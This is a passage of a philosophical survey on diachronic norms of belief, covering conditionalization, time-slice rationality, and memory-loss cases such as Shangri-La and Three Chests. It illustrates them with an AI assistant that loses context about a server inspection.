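The expected error is 0.16 at a credence of 0.8 and 0.20 at 0.6. Certainty in H would also give 0.20, so by this measure the agent expects overconfidence to be as inaccurate here as too much doubt. The error is lowest at 0.8 because the squared term is zero there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives the general result for any measure by which every coherent credence function has the lowest expected error when its own probabilities are used to calculate it.

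Unlike the betting argument, this argument does not support Reflection. At dinner, you expect your later credence of 0.10 that dinner was spaghetti to be much less accurate than your present credence of 0.99, so you have good reason not to defer to it.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Brown's practical argument that an agent choosing between updating rules always maximizes its expected utility by conditionalizing. Suppose that calling out an engineer costs $70 and saves $100 if H, "the server is broken", is true. At a credence of 0.8 in H, an agent expects to gain $10 by calling, but at 0.6 it expects to lose $10 and won't call. Judged by its original credences, an agent at 0.6 passes up an expected $10 every time it learns E.

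All these comparisons use the agent's original credences. Suppose the agent has already moved to 0.6. Its new credences give 0.6 an expected error of 0.24 and 0.8 an expected error of 0.28, so it now expects to be more accurate if it stays at 0.6. This is guaranteed by the measure of accuracy, which makes every coherent agent expect its own credences to be the most accurate. The theorem gives the earlier agent a reason to plan to conditionalize, but it doesn't obviously give the later agent a reason to carry out that plan.

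Pettigrew (2023), in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, defends a version that he and Leitgeb proposed years earlier, which applies after the evidence arrives. The later agent weighs its options using its old credences, but counts only the possibilities compatible with its new evidence. This again favours 0.8. But the argument assumes that the later agent has reason to use its old credences, which an opponent may deny.

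*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Briggs and Pettigrew 2018) gives another argument, which doesn't rely on the agent's expectations. It considers the earlier and later credences together. If an agent violates conditionalization, some other combination of earlier and later credences is certain to be more accurate overall. The agent in the example starts with credences of 0.40 in "E and H", 0.10 in "E and not H" and 0.50 in "not E", and has 0.60 in H after learning E. A second agent starts with 0.35, 0.16 and 0.49, and has 0.65 in H after learning E. The table adds up each agent's squared errors over the three possibilities, before and after learning whether E is true.

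| What is true | Original agent | Alternative agent |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| E and not H | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Not E | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The alternative does slightly better in every case, so something is wrong with the original combination, but the result doesn't show which part to change. The agent might say on reflection that its earlier credences were mistaken and that 0.60 is right. It can't go back and change those credences, so the result doesn't determine what it should believe now. But an agent can't defend 0.60 this way if it sees nothing wrong with its earlier credences and has learned only E.

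### Building a copy of yourself

The arguments so far don't separate conservatives from evidentialists, because an agent that remembers its evidence can usually reach the same credence on either view. Schwarz's Vat case is designed to separate them. On Monday you start to build an exact duplicate of your brain, which will live in a vat. You are confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. How confident should you now be that you are not the brain in the vat?

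The evidentialist answer is about 0.5, on three assumptions:

1. Your evidence makes it very likely that you are one of these two.
2. If two people in the same world are the same internally, your evidence can't be compatible with being one of them and incompatible with being the other.
3. If your evidence leaves open two positions in the same world, it supports them equally.

Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are an ordinary person. You expected all along to have a duplicate on Friday, and you never saw this as a reason to doubt who you were.

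The conflict remains even if you reject the third assumption. If the evidence favoured your being the ordinary person by 100 to 1, the evidentialist answer would be about 0.99, but on Monday you may have been more confident than that. Saying that your evidence rules out being in a vat doesn't help either, because you could copy your whole body and the kitchen around it instead.

In the whole-body version, Schwarz offers you a bet on Monday that costs $0.90 and pays $1 if you once went to school. You accept, but on Saturday you think you may well be a duplicate that has never been to school, so you sell the bet back for $0.60, for a certain loss of $0.30. Whether you once went to school can't change between Monday and Saturday, so both transactions concern the same proposition. Your beliefs have also become less accurate, as you could have predicted on Monday, because you no longer know where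 you were born or whether you were ever a child.

An evidentialist might point out that the duplicate reasons in the same way. If Schwarz makes both of you the same offer on Saturday, he gains $0.30 from you but loses $0.60 to the duplicate, which really hasn't been to school, so you and the duplicate together make a profit. Schwarz replies that the bookmaker's profit doesn't matter. His argument needs only the premise that an ideally rational agent that cares only about its own wealth wouldn't knowingly and avoidably lose money.

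The evidentialist doctrine also permits what Salow calls intentionally biased inquiry, in which someone arranges her future evidence to reach a conclusion she likes. Suppose you find a lump in your neck and think it equally likely to be cancer or a harmless cyst. You then have 100 copies of yourself made, all with harmless cysts. If you afterwards give equal credence to being each of the 101 people, your credence that your own lump is harmless rises from 0.5 to about 0.995. The copies have nothing to do with your health, so the reassurance is worthless. Schwarz points out that evidentialism should be the last view to allow this kind of wishful thinking.

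An obvious reply is that your reasoning is fine, and you are less accurate and easier to exploit only because you have lost information. Schwarz answers that nothing in the case forces you to lose information. Your brain still works, and you could have kept believing that you were an ordinary person. This answer is convincing for an agent that still has its earlier beliefs, but an assistant whose context has been erased can't keep them, so the case gives it much less guidance.

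### The Fission Gamble

Schwarz designed his last case to avoid the complaint about lost information. You and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads. If it lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies, and you and the copies wake up in 100 identical rooms, one in each. If it lands tails, the machine splits you instead, and Pedro wakes up in the remaining room. You know all this beforehand. When you wake up, you can tell that you aren't Pedro or one of his copies. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

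The conservative answer is 0.99, because nothing unexpected has happened. The evidentialist calculation starts from the fact that you are one of 100 people who have just woken up. If the coin landed heads, only one of the 100 isn't a Pedro. If it landed tails, 99 of them aren't. The credence in heads should therefore be

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

You haven't forgotten anything, and you could easily keep your credence of 0.99. If you expect your credence to fall to 0.5 whenever you wake up, you also seem vulnerable to another Dutch book and to more biased inquiry.

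One objection is that nobody survives being split, so waking up proves the coin landed heads. Schwarz replies that what matters is whether one state of belief develops from another, whatever we say about personal identity. Otherwise we could refute the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which something like personal fission happens constantly, just by noticing that we still exist. Evidentialists could also reach 0.99 by giving the products of fission a lower probability from the start, but Schwarz sees no reason to do this except to avoid the conflict.

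The accuracy argument is less decisive here than it looks, because tails produces 99 of you. If each outcome of the toss counts once, the expected squared error is about 0.01 at a credence of 0.99 and 0.25 at 0.5, so keeping your credence is much better. If you add up the errors of all your copies instead, the expected total is about 0.97 at 0.99 and 0.495 at 0.5, so changing it is better. Schwarz admits that it is similarly unclear how to count your profits or losses from the bets if the coin lands tails.

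Schwarz could reply that the copies inherit one earlier belief and that the norms concern how that belief should develop, but his opponents deny that the earlier belief has authority over what the copies should believe now. He also concedes that most of his examples are far-fetched and that evidentialism may give sensible results in ordinary life, as it does for the build server while the assistant remembers the inspection.

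## The case against giving past credences authority

Suppose a colleague had inspected the server on Monday instead of the assistant, and had reached the same credences on the same evidence. If the assistant knew this on Thursday, it would have as much reason to rely on her inspection as on its own. Christensen asks more generally why your own earlier credences should count for more than those of an equally well-informed stranger. This question is awkward for conditionalization, which requires your credences to fit your own earlier ones but not anyone else's.

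### Time-slice rationality

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, thinks your earlier credences shouldn't count for more. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. In his view, the norms that apply between two time-slices of one person are no different from those that apply between two people. He defends two theses:

- **Synchronicity:** your past and future attitudes make no direct difference to which attitudes you ought to have now.
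- **Impartiality:** your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should affect your present ones only in the way that your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

The past can still matter indirectly, through memory or notes. Monday's inspection can affect what the assistant should believe on Thursday if it left a memory or a note that the assistant can read then, because what the assistant remembers or reads is part of its present state.

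The obvious objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything. Frank seems irrational, yet the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt may all be perfectly rational while defending a dozen interpretations between them. Hedden explains the difference by their evidence, without requiring people to agree with their past selves. The physicists presumably have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day. If the physicists all had the same total evidence, they should agree too.

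Impartiality also leads Hedden to replace Reflection, the rule that you should defer to your future credences. He would have you defer to anyone you regard as an expert, meaning someone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally:

cr(H given that an expert's credence in H is n) = n.

The expert can be a weather forecaster or yourself at another time. Monday's assistant isn't an expert for Thursday's assistant in this sense, even if Thursday's assistant no longer has the inspection in its context, because Monday's assistant never saw the failed test.

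### Why the past might not matter

Hedden's first argument is about personal identity. A teletransporter scans and vaporizes a woman called Pre and creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty and Righty, in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Conditionalization ties Lefty to Pre's credences only if Lefty is Pre. But if Lefty learns something new, we can surely work out what she should believe from her evidence without first settling whether she is Pre.

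A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity, which links Pre to both duplicates. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a rule could make your earlier credences constrain you more strongly the more continuous you are with the person who had them. He also thinks the defender must explain why continuity should matter at all, since it is usually not evidence about whether a belief is true.

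Hedden's second argument starts from a moderate internalism, the view that what you ought to believe depends only on your present mental states. Two people in the same mental state should therefore have the same credences, even if their histories differ. Conditionalization can require them to have different ones, most obviously when one of them has forgotten some evidence. Hedden's internalism is weak enough to fit the views of some philosophers who wouldn't usually count as internalists. Williamson, for example, thinks your evidence is everything you know, and he counts knowledge as a mental state.

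The betting argument for conditionalization doesn't persuade Hedden. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each make the choice that is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither has to be irrational. Hedden thinks a bookmaker who exploits a difference between your earlier and later credences puts your two selves in the same position. Calling the result irrational assumes that your time-slices must cohere in a way that two people needn't, and Hedden denies this.

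The same dispute arises in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies idealized agents. Anthony DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent carry out the plans it earlier judged best. For beliefs, the relevant plan is to conditionalize on whatever evidence turns up, which the accuracy theorems support. A supporter of dynamic consistency would say that Thursday's assistant should adopt 0.754 because Monday's assistant had good reason to plan on it. On the time-slice view, it should adopt 0.754 only if the evidence it has on Thursday supports that number.

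### Starting again from the ur-prior

If past credences have no authority, something else has to rule out Frank's changes of mind. Hedden relies on a principle called Uniqueness, which says that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of opinion rational. For an agent with precise credences, this means that there is one rational ur-prior. His replacement for conditionalization is then

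present cr(H) = ur(H given total present evidence).

The formula contains no earlier credences. It still agrees with conditionalization as long as the agent only gains evidence. Suppose an agent's total evidence is first E1 and later E1 and E2. Its first credences, cr1, come from conditioning the ur-prior on E1. By the ratio definition,

cr1(H given E2) = ur(H and E2 given E1) / ur(E2 given E1) = ur(H given E1 and E2).

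The left-hand side is the credence that conditionalization requires after the agent learns E2. The right-hand side is the credence that Hedden's formula gives.

In the server example, let H be "the server is broken on Thursday", E1 be Monday's inspection, and E2 be Thursday's failed test. If the assistant always knows the date, the transition model and the test's error rates, both rules give H a credence of 0.754, as before.

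The two rules give different results if the assistant loses the evidence from the inspection. Its total evidence before the test no longer includes E1, so Hedden's formula moves its credence from 0.254 to 0.5, although it has learned nothing about the server. After the failed test, the formula gives 0.9, while conditionalization still requires the assistant to adopt Monday's conditional credence of 0.754. Hedden counts this difference in his favour, because he thinks it is unfortunate to lose evidence but not irrational to respond to the loss.

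Suppose someone's prejudice makes her forget all the evidence against a claim she would like to be true, and she later loses the prejudice. Hedden accepts the uncomfortable consequence that her belief in the claim may now be rational. He compares her to someone whose prejudice kept her away from the conferences and bookshops where she would have found the evidence. Similarly, if an assistant's context summary had left out only the bad test results, and the assistant had no reason to suspect the omission, its optimism would be rational, though badly informed.

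Uniqueness is controversial. One of Hedden's arguments for it is that evidence can't support the same claim to two different degrees. Another is that if several opinions were permissible, you would have to regard your own as arbitrary. He also responds to an apparent counterexample, in which jurors hear the same case and disagree. He points out that jurors bring different background information to the case, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable.

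Explaining what makes one ur-prior uniquely rational is harder. Philosophers haven't found formal rules that single one out, and Hedden appeals instead to values such as simplicity and explanatory power. Where these conflict and no weighting is best, he thinks the agent should have unsharp credences that cover all the reasonable weightings. In the earlier example, the evidence seemed to permit a credence of either 0.7 or 0.8. Schwarz wanted an agent with 0.7 to keep it, whereas Hedden would say the agent should never have settled on 0.7.

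### Two replacements and a third

Meacham has suggested a synchronic rule that doesn't need Uniqueness, though he doesn't endorse the view that all norms are synchronic. His rule uses the agent's present beliefs about what its earlier credences were. If p1, p2 and so on are the credence functions it might have had before learning E, then

new cr(H) = sum over i of cr(my previous credence function was pi) × pi(H given E).

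Suppose that on Thursday the assistant is 0.8 confident that its earlier credence that the server was broken, given a failed test, was 0.754, and 0.2 confident that it was 0.9. After the test fails, its credence that the server is broken should be 0.8 × 0.754 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

Cassell (2025), in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, accepts the arguments for a synchronic rule for the sake of discussion, but thinks both replacements fail. Meacham's rule gives no answer when the agent has no opinion about its earlier credences, which she thinks is very common. It also matches conditionalization only if the agent is certain what those credences were and is right. She concludes that Meacham's rule may be too unlike conditionalization to count as a substitute.

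Cassell's objection to Hedden's rule is that an agent's total evidence may contradict itself. If a bird looked blue to you yesterday but doesn't today, and you remember yesterday's evidence, then your evidence includes both "the bird is blue" and "the bird is not blue", and you can't condition on a contradiction. An easy way to avoid this is to say that your evidence is only that the bird looked blue yesterday and doesn't look blue today, which is consistent. Cassell rejects this because she thinks a formal theory should stay neutral about what evidence is, and Hedden presents that neutrality as an advantage of his view. Her objection is therefore fairly mild, since someone who is happy to describe evidence in terms of appearances can keep Hedden's rule and give up the claim to neutrality.

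Cassell's own rule keeps the unique ur-prior but lets the agent give different weights to conflicting pieces of evidence. The weight of each piece is the agent's present confidence that it came from a more reliable process than its rivals did:

new cr(H) = sum over i of ur(H given Ei) × weight of Ei.

Suppose the assistant remembers reading Thursday's result as a failure, but when it looks again, the result appears to be a pass. It is 0.75 confident that the first reading was more reliable. If it still remembers Monday's inspection, its credence that the server is broken should be 0.75 × 0.754 + 0.25 × 0.036, or about 0.57. If it had no idea which reading was more reliable, it would give each a weight of 0.5.

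This prevents the contradiction, but the weights seem to measure the wrong thing. Suppose you know that two instruments are almost worthless and are certain that the first is very slightly better. Cassell's rule gives the first reading a weight of 1, so you would be certain that it is correct. She acknowledges that her measure ignores how much more reliable one source is than another, and she offers it mainly as an illustration. A better rule would weight each reading by the probability that it is correct, given everything the agent now knows about the two sources. Hedden's formula already does this if the evidence consists of the readings themselves.

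### Why changing your mind looks irrational

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody 2019) offers an explanation of why people would find diachronic norms so plausible even if there were none. It doesn't take a side on whether the norms exist, and its cases are about choices.

In one example, you are on a game show with a beach holiday in one box and a skiing holiday in the other. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in that box. Then you change your mind and take the skiing holiday, which costs you the voucher. In a second example, you don't know which box contains the holiday you prefer, but there is a five-sixths chance that it is box B. You put the voucher in box B, discover that your preferred holiday is in box A, and take box A. Both times you lose $50 that a different pair of choices would have saved, but only the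 first case seems irrational.

Doody thinks the difference is that you could have hidden the first mistake. If you had taken the beach holiday, nobody would have known that your preferences had changed. In the second show, everyone can see that you bet on the wrong box. People depend on cooperating with others, who want partners who are predictable and don't make losing bets. Doody suggests that we have therefore come to want, for its own sake, a flattering and plausible story about ourselves. Someone who passes up an easy chance to protect that story commits a synchronic fault, because she fails to do what would best satisfy her present desires.

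Sarah Moss, who also defends a time-slice view, starts from the fact that we often forgive people for changing their minds. Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. In Doody's version, he joins the army, finishes his training and then goes home. He would have done better to stay home, but few people would call him irrational. Moss thinks that changing your mind is never forbidden in itself. When someone does it quickly, repeatedly or for strategic reasons, we suspect that she hasn't genuinely changed her mind. Doody replies that believers in diachronic norms can explain our leniency too, since a person can violate a norm without deserving blame.

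Doody's explanation might extend to opinions, since a physicist who switches theories every few hours would be hard to work with. It gives us some reason to trust our reaction to Frank less, because we might react the same way even if there were no diachronic norms. It is a weaker objection to arguments for those norms that don't start from these reactions, such as the argument from expected accuracy.

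### Norms for processes

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants Hedden's internalism and even Synchronicity, but denies that they rule out diachronic norms. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any single instant, but movement takes an interval of time. Podgorski thinks some norms are like a police officer's order not to move, which nobody can disobey at a single instant. What you should believe at each moment may depend only on your mental states at that moment, while separate norms apply to how you reason over a minute.

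Podgorski holds that diachronic norms govern processes, by which he means continuous causal sequences of mental states. This helps with the teletransporter case because, if the norms are about how one mental state causes another, it is clear why they apply within a causally connected series of states and not between strangers. If the connection is weaker, different causal processes are taking place, so the norms apply to different things.

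In one of Podgorski's examples, your friend Minnie delights in breaking her promises, but she is superstitious and keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she has promised to come to your party. You start to form the belief that she will come, which takes a moment, and at the instant you finish, you forget the date. The evidence you have at that instant suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks it would be bizarre for you to have formed the belief that she won't, since you would have had to ignore excellent evidence throughout your reasoning.

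Hlobil (2015) argues in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that some norms apply to the transition between beliefs. The argument doesn't involve forgetting, and the following example has the same logical form. Two engineers know that a warning light is on if the server is broken and off if it is sound, and they see that the light is off. One reasons that if the server were broken, the light would be on, so the server must be sound. The other reasons that if the server is sound, the light is off, and the light is off, so the server must be sound. They have the same beliefs before and after, but the second engineer has committed a fallacy.

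A defender of the time-slice view could say that the second engineer's fault is in her present state, because she now believes something for a bad reason. Hlobil answers with the case of a third person, in whom a demon has planted the same belief, based on the same bad reason. The third person shares that fault but hasn't reasoned fallaciously, so the second engineer must have done something else wrong.

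In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden is not convinced by Podgorski's particular cases. He would accept requirements on reasoning if they derive from more fundamental synchronic ones. Hlobil doubts that they always do. You can become justified in believing "if B, then C" by supposing B and working out that C follows, and in such cases the norms for reasoning seem more basic.

Hedden may have to concede something here, but that would do little to help his opponents in the server case. Hlobil explicitly does not challenge Synchronicity. Two assistants could reason faultlessly on Thursday and reach different credences, 0.754 and 0.9, because only one still had the inspection in its context. A ban on fallacies wouldn't favour either answer.

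### Apples

Schwarz's version of the process reply gives earlier credences a larger role. In his Apples case, two apples went in and one came out. To work out how many are left, you can't rely only on seeing one come out, but have to subtract it from the number you already believed were there.

The case suggests an answer to Christensen. A stranger may have counted as carefully as you did, but you are adjusting your own count. Schwarz treats your earlier credences as the shift rule does, as the starting point of a process rather than advice for a later self to weigh. The Bayesian filter for the server likewise corrects its one stored number and keeps no record of the inspection.

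A time-slice theorist can reply that you now remember two apples going in, so your present evidence already supports the answer. But you might still believe there were two and have forgotten how you came to believe it. The theorist then has to decide whether that belief is itself evidence, and Podgorski shows why this is difficult. If beliefs count as evidence, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do, and Uniqueness no longer explains what is wrong with him. If only present perceptual experience counts, an agent has too little evidence to justify much. The natural compromise is to count apparent memories as well, which provides enough evidence for most people in most cases, but not for a filter that stores only a number.

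### A norm between the two

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Jennifer Carr accepts diachronic norms and so gives up the strictest internalism. But she wants to replace conditionalization with something that keeps part of what internalists find attractive, especially in cases of forgetting.

On one intermediate norm, an agent should change its credences only when it gains or loses evidence. Frank violates this norm because his evidence stays the same all day, and we can reach that verdict without assuming Uniqueness. The norm also allows an assistant that has lost the result of Monday's inspection to stop acting as though it still had it. The table compares the three approaches.

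| Situation | Conditionalization | Synchronic rule with Uniqueness | Intermediate norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant remembers the inspection and the test fails | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| The assistant loses the inspection and the test fails | 0.754 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The evidence seems to permit 0.7 or 0.8, and an agent with 0.7 learns and forgets nothing | 0.7 | A set that includes both | 0.7 |

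The intermediate norm gives attractive answers in all three rows, but it needs a further rule for setting credences after a loss. In the second row, the answer of 0.9 comes from the transition model and error rates given in the example. Where these aren't given, the agent could condition its own ur-prior on its remaining evidence. Its past would then still have some authority, because it would have to keep its original ur-prior even if others were equally reasonable. That is a much weaker demand than keeping every credence it formed, but Hedden would still ask why an arbitrary choice made long ago should bind the agent now.

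### When the process is cut off

A reset resembles another of Podgorski's examples. A woman starts reasoning from some evidence, but halfway through, lightning strikes her, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning strikes a second woman, giving her the same evidence and putting her brain in the state of someone halfway through the same reasoning, which she then completes. Together, the two halves match the mental states of someone who reasoned normally from start to finish. But neither woman formed a belief in response to the evidence, so Podgorski thinks a theory that covers only separate moments misses something.

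The lightning interrupted the first woman, so she hasn't reasoned badly. An erased assistant with no note from Monday is in a similar position on Thursday. It has no surviving beliefs about the server to update, so it breaks no norm on processes by starting afresh and answering 0.9. The process reply therefore gives no reason for an agent to build on credences it no longer has.

A note doesn't make the process continuous in Podgorski's sense, even though the inspection caused the note and the note affects Thursday's answer, because a stored file isn't a mental state on any ordinary view. The assistant also has to interpret and assess the note, as it would an expert's opinion.

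An assistant rereads its earlier messages even within a session, which is a problem for the process reply. If rereading always breaks a process, the reply hardly applies to assistants. If it doesn't, the defender has to explain why rereading a note is different. The best answer is probably that the difference is one of degree. Within a session, the assistant automatically gets the whole text back and usually continues from it without assessing its author. A summary gives it less, and a note found in a directory may give it only a single sentence, which it has to interpret. Podgorski can accept differences of degree, but they leave no sharp point at which Monday's credences stop being the assistant's own.

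Truncation can also interrupt a single piece of reasoning. Suppose the assistant reads the inspection log and reasons at length, but the log drops out of its context just before it answers. As with Minnie, it would be odd for the assistant to ignore the log in its answer when the log had guided all its reasoning. But Podgorski allows that once you have forgotten the date of Minnie's promise, you may have to stop believing that she will come. His argument applies to a conclusion only at the moment the agent reaches it, and Monday's assistant reached its conclusion three days before the test failed.

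## What an agent should believe after losing its memory

An assistant that has lost its memory of Monday's inspection doesn't violate any norm of reasoning by starting afresh, but it still needs a credence about the server. Conditionalization can't supply a sensible one, because an agent that conditionalizes can never give up a certainty, even after forgetting the whole episode in which it became certain.

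### A dinner and a mountain path

The philosopher William Talbott used the spaghetti dinner example in 1991 against both Reflection and conditionalization. Suppose you are certain at dinner that you are eating spaghetti. A year later, you remember only how often you used to eat it, so your credence that you had it on that date has dropped to 0.1. The claim is about a fixed date and you have learned nothing that counts against it, so conditionalization requires you to stay certain. But 0.1 seems to be the only sensible credence given your remaining evidence.

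Frank Arntzenius published a stranger case in 2003. The law of Shangri-La bars anyone who would still know, once inside, which path they took to get there. You know this in advance, and you know that a fair coin will decide your path, with heads sending you through the mountains and tails by the sea. You also know that if you come by the sea, the guardians will replace your memories at the gate with memories of a journey through the mountains, and that if you come through the mountains, they will leave your memories alone.

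Suppose a fair coin decides your route to Shangri-La: the mountains if it lands heads, the sea if it lands tails. If you come by sea, the guardians will replace your memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains when you enter. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path you can see where you are, so you are certain of heads. Arntzenius thinks that your credence should fall to 1/2 once you are inside, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. Conditionalization requires you to stay certain, since nothing you learn at the gate surprises you. Yet you haven't forgotten anything. Your memories of the mountains are real, and they stop being useful evidence only because the guardians would have faked them if the coin had landed tails.

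### Generalized Conditionalization

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, presents a replacement for conditionalization that is meant to give the intuitive answer in such cases. Take an earlier time t and a later time u. Let Lost be the conjunction of everything the agent was certain of at t but not at u, and let Gained be the conjunction of everything it is certain of at u but wasn't at t. Generalized Conditionalization requires that

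cr at u (H given Lost) = cr at t (H given Gained),

provided that the agent's credence in Lost at u and its credence in Gained at t are both above zero. In words, the later credence, on the supposition of what the agent has forgotten, should equal the earlier credence, on the supposition of what it has learned since. If the agent has forgotten nothing, Lost is a trivial truth and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

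Smith (2013), reviewing Titelbaum's *Quitting Certainties*, gives an example with a die. Before the roll, your credence in a six is 1/6. You see a six and become certain of it. A year later, you have forgotten the result. You now have the same relevant information as before the roll, so your credence should be 1/6 again. You couldn't work this out by comparing the present with the moment after the roll, which shows only that your credence in a six, supposing that you rolled a six, should be 1.

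The server example requires both kinds of comparison. Let H be the dated claim that the server is broken on Thursday, and suppose the assistant knows the test's error rates and the transition model throughout.

- Compared with Monday afternoon, the assistant on Thursday has lost the inspection's result and gained the failed test. Its credence in H, given the inspection's result, should therefore equal Monday's credence in H given a failed test on Thursday, which was 0.754.
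- Compared with Sunday, before the inspection, it has gained the failed test and lost nothing relevant. On Sunday its credence in H given a failed test on Thursday was 0.9, so on Thursday its credence in H should be 0.9.

These requirements are compatible, and an assistant that meets both has kept Monday's opinion as a conditional credence. If a record then makes it certain of the inspection's result again, it can conditionalize and return to 0.754. (A record that it only partly trusts will move it only part of the way.)

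The 0.9 is a weighted average that includes the 0.754. Suppose that inspections give the wrong verdict 2% of the time, whether or not the server is sound, and that the assistant knows somebody inspected the server on Monday but not what they found. After the failed test, it should have a credence of about 0.30 that the inspection found no fault and about 0.70 that it found one. The probability that the server is broken is 0.754 in the first case and about 0.964 in the second, which gives a weighted average of 0.9.

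An agent that conditions one ur-prior on its evidence at each time obeys this rule, because both sides of the equation then equal ur(H given everything it was certain of at either time). The rule only requires an agent to respond to a loss by its own earlier standards, not to share an ur-prior with everyone else, so it provides the intermediate norm between Hedden's and conditionalization. *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012), a chapter of Titelbaum's book, also derives from the rule a version of Reflection for agents that both gain and lose information. It implies that, at dinner, you should agree with what your forgetful later self would believe on the supposition of everything it had forgotten.

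### Fading memories

Smith objects that people usually forget gradually. If your confidence that you rolled a six slips from certainty to 0.99, and you have no other relevant certainties, the rule requires it to drop straight to 1/6. A defender could say that you are still certain that you *seem* to remember a six, which might keep your credence at 0.99. But at some point you will stop being certain of that too, and the rule will then require the same drop. Your confidence would decline smoothly only if you had many relevant certainties and lost them one at a time, and Smith doubts that every small drop in confidence involves losing a certainty. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence handles gradual change better, but only if you were never fully certain of the roll.

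The objection matters less for an assistant. Erasure is sudden, like the bump on the head that Smith sets aside. Repeated compaction is more like fading. For example, "inspected on Monday, 2% chance of a fault" becomes "server checked, no problems" and then "server fine". But at each stage the assistant can be practically certain of the words in its context, so it does have certainties to lose one by one.

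Shangri-La shows a different limitation of Generalized Conditionalization, which takes the agent's certainties at each time as given. If the mountain traveller stops being certain of her route, then under the rule her credence should return to what it was before the toss, 1/2. If she stays certain, she has lost nothing, and her certainty is consistent with the rule. But the rule can't settle whether she *should* stop being certain, which is the whole difficulty, because nobody has touched her memory.

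Spohn likewise has a rule for rearranging an agent's beliefs after forgetting or other unfavourable changes to them. He classes forgetting as "arational", so the rule applies to how the agent reorganizes its remaining beliefs, not to the loss itself. He gives separate principles for an agent that foresees the loss, and extends Reflection to that case, as Titelbaum does. Separating actual from foreseen loss is useful because the diner has lost a memory, whereas the mountain traveller could have lost one but didn't.

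### Planning for the gate

In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz asks what the traveller to Shangri-La should plan to believe. Schwarz lets her choose beforehand how her beliefs will change at the gate, with the aim of making them as accurate as possible.

If she is already on the mountain path, she should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. If she is on the sea path, and the guardians will plant false memories but leave her beliefs alone, she should plan to stay confident that she came by the sea. She would seem to remember mountains whichever way she came, so the memories are no evidence about her route. Schwarz reaches the same conclusion in *What if I went by the Sea?*, where he contrasts this traveller with one whose beliefs the guardians also change.

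In the harder variations, her later belief about the route doesn't depend on her earlier one, so she will end up with the same belief whichever way she came. If she can choose that belief while she is on the mountain path, she should choose to be confident that she came through the mountains. If she must choose before the toss, she should choose a credence of 1/2, because that plan has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a plan to be certain of the mountains has one of 0.5. Once she is on the mountain path, she will regret having chosen 1/2, because she will know that certainty would have had no error.

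Schwarz then replaces the traveller with a robot whose memory of its route the gate will wipe. The engineers don't know how the coin will land, so they do best to make the robot undecided. But he wonders why their ignorance should matter, since if the coin lands heads, the most accurate robot is one that is certain of the mountains whatever happens. He answers that a rational design does best by the standards of an ur-prior with no information about the toss, and those standards favour an undecided robot. He accepts the odd consequence that a traveller who keeps her belief by making a plan while on the mountain path is planning to update irrationally, though the plan is a good one because she has information the ur-prior lacks.

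A developer who sets a default for every session of the assistant is in the engineers' position. The developer doesn't know what Monday's inspection will find, and so should have Thursday's assistant start from 0.5. Monday's assistant knows the result and would choose 0.254, but if its memory is erased, it can influence Thursday's starting point only through something its successor can read.

### Three Chests

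An evidentialist could try to preserve the mountain traveller's certainty by adopting a historical conception of evidence, which counts genuine memories as evidence but not planted ones. Her memories of the mountains are genuine, so her evidence would still favour heads. The same approach might help in the Vat case, since the duplicate brain has no genuine memories of an earlier life. Schwarz designed another example to show what is wrong with this approach.

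You are looking at three chests, one red, one green and one blue. One of them holds a treasure, and you have a credence of 1/3 that it is in any given chest. On Monday you look inside the red chest. If the treasure is there, at midnight somebody will put you into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. On Tuesday you look inside the green chest, and the same rule applies. On Wednesday the experiment is over. You know all this from the start.

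| Where the treasure is | Your genuine memories on Wednesday | Credence in Blue on the historical conception |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The green chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Green | The red chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Blue | Both chests were empty | Near 1 |

Your credence that the treasure is in the blue chest therefore rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2, wherever the treasure is. You can predict this on Sunday, and so can a bookmaker. He sells you a bet for 0.67 that pays 1 if the treasure isn't in the blue chest, and on Wednesday he buys it back for 0.50 or less, so you lose at least 0.17. You could also fool yourself deliberately. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could have somebody put the treasure in the blue chest if and only if the lump was harmless, and by Wednesday you would be more confident that it was harmless.

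Ideally you would keep whatever you learned. If you saw the treasure in the red chest, you would still be confident of Red on Wednesday. You could manage this despite the tampering if you were disposed to become confident of Red on Monday night whatever you had seen, because the tampering would leave that confidence in place. But you would be right only by luck, and you would have needed a different disposition if the treasure had been in another chest.

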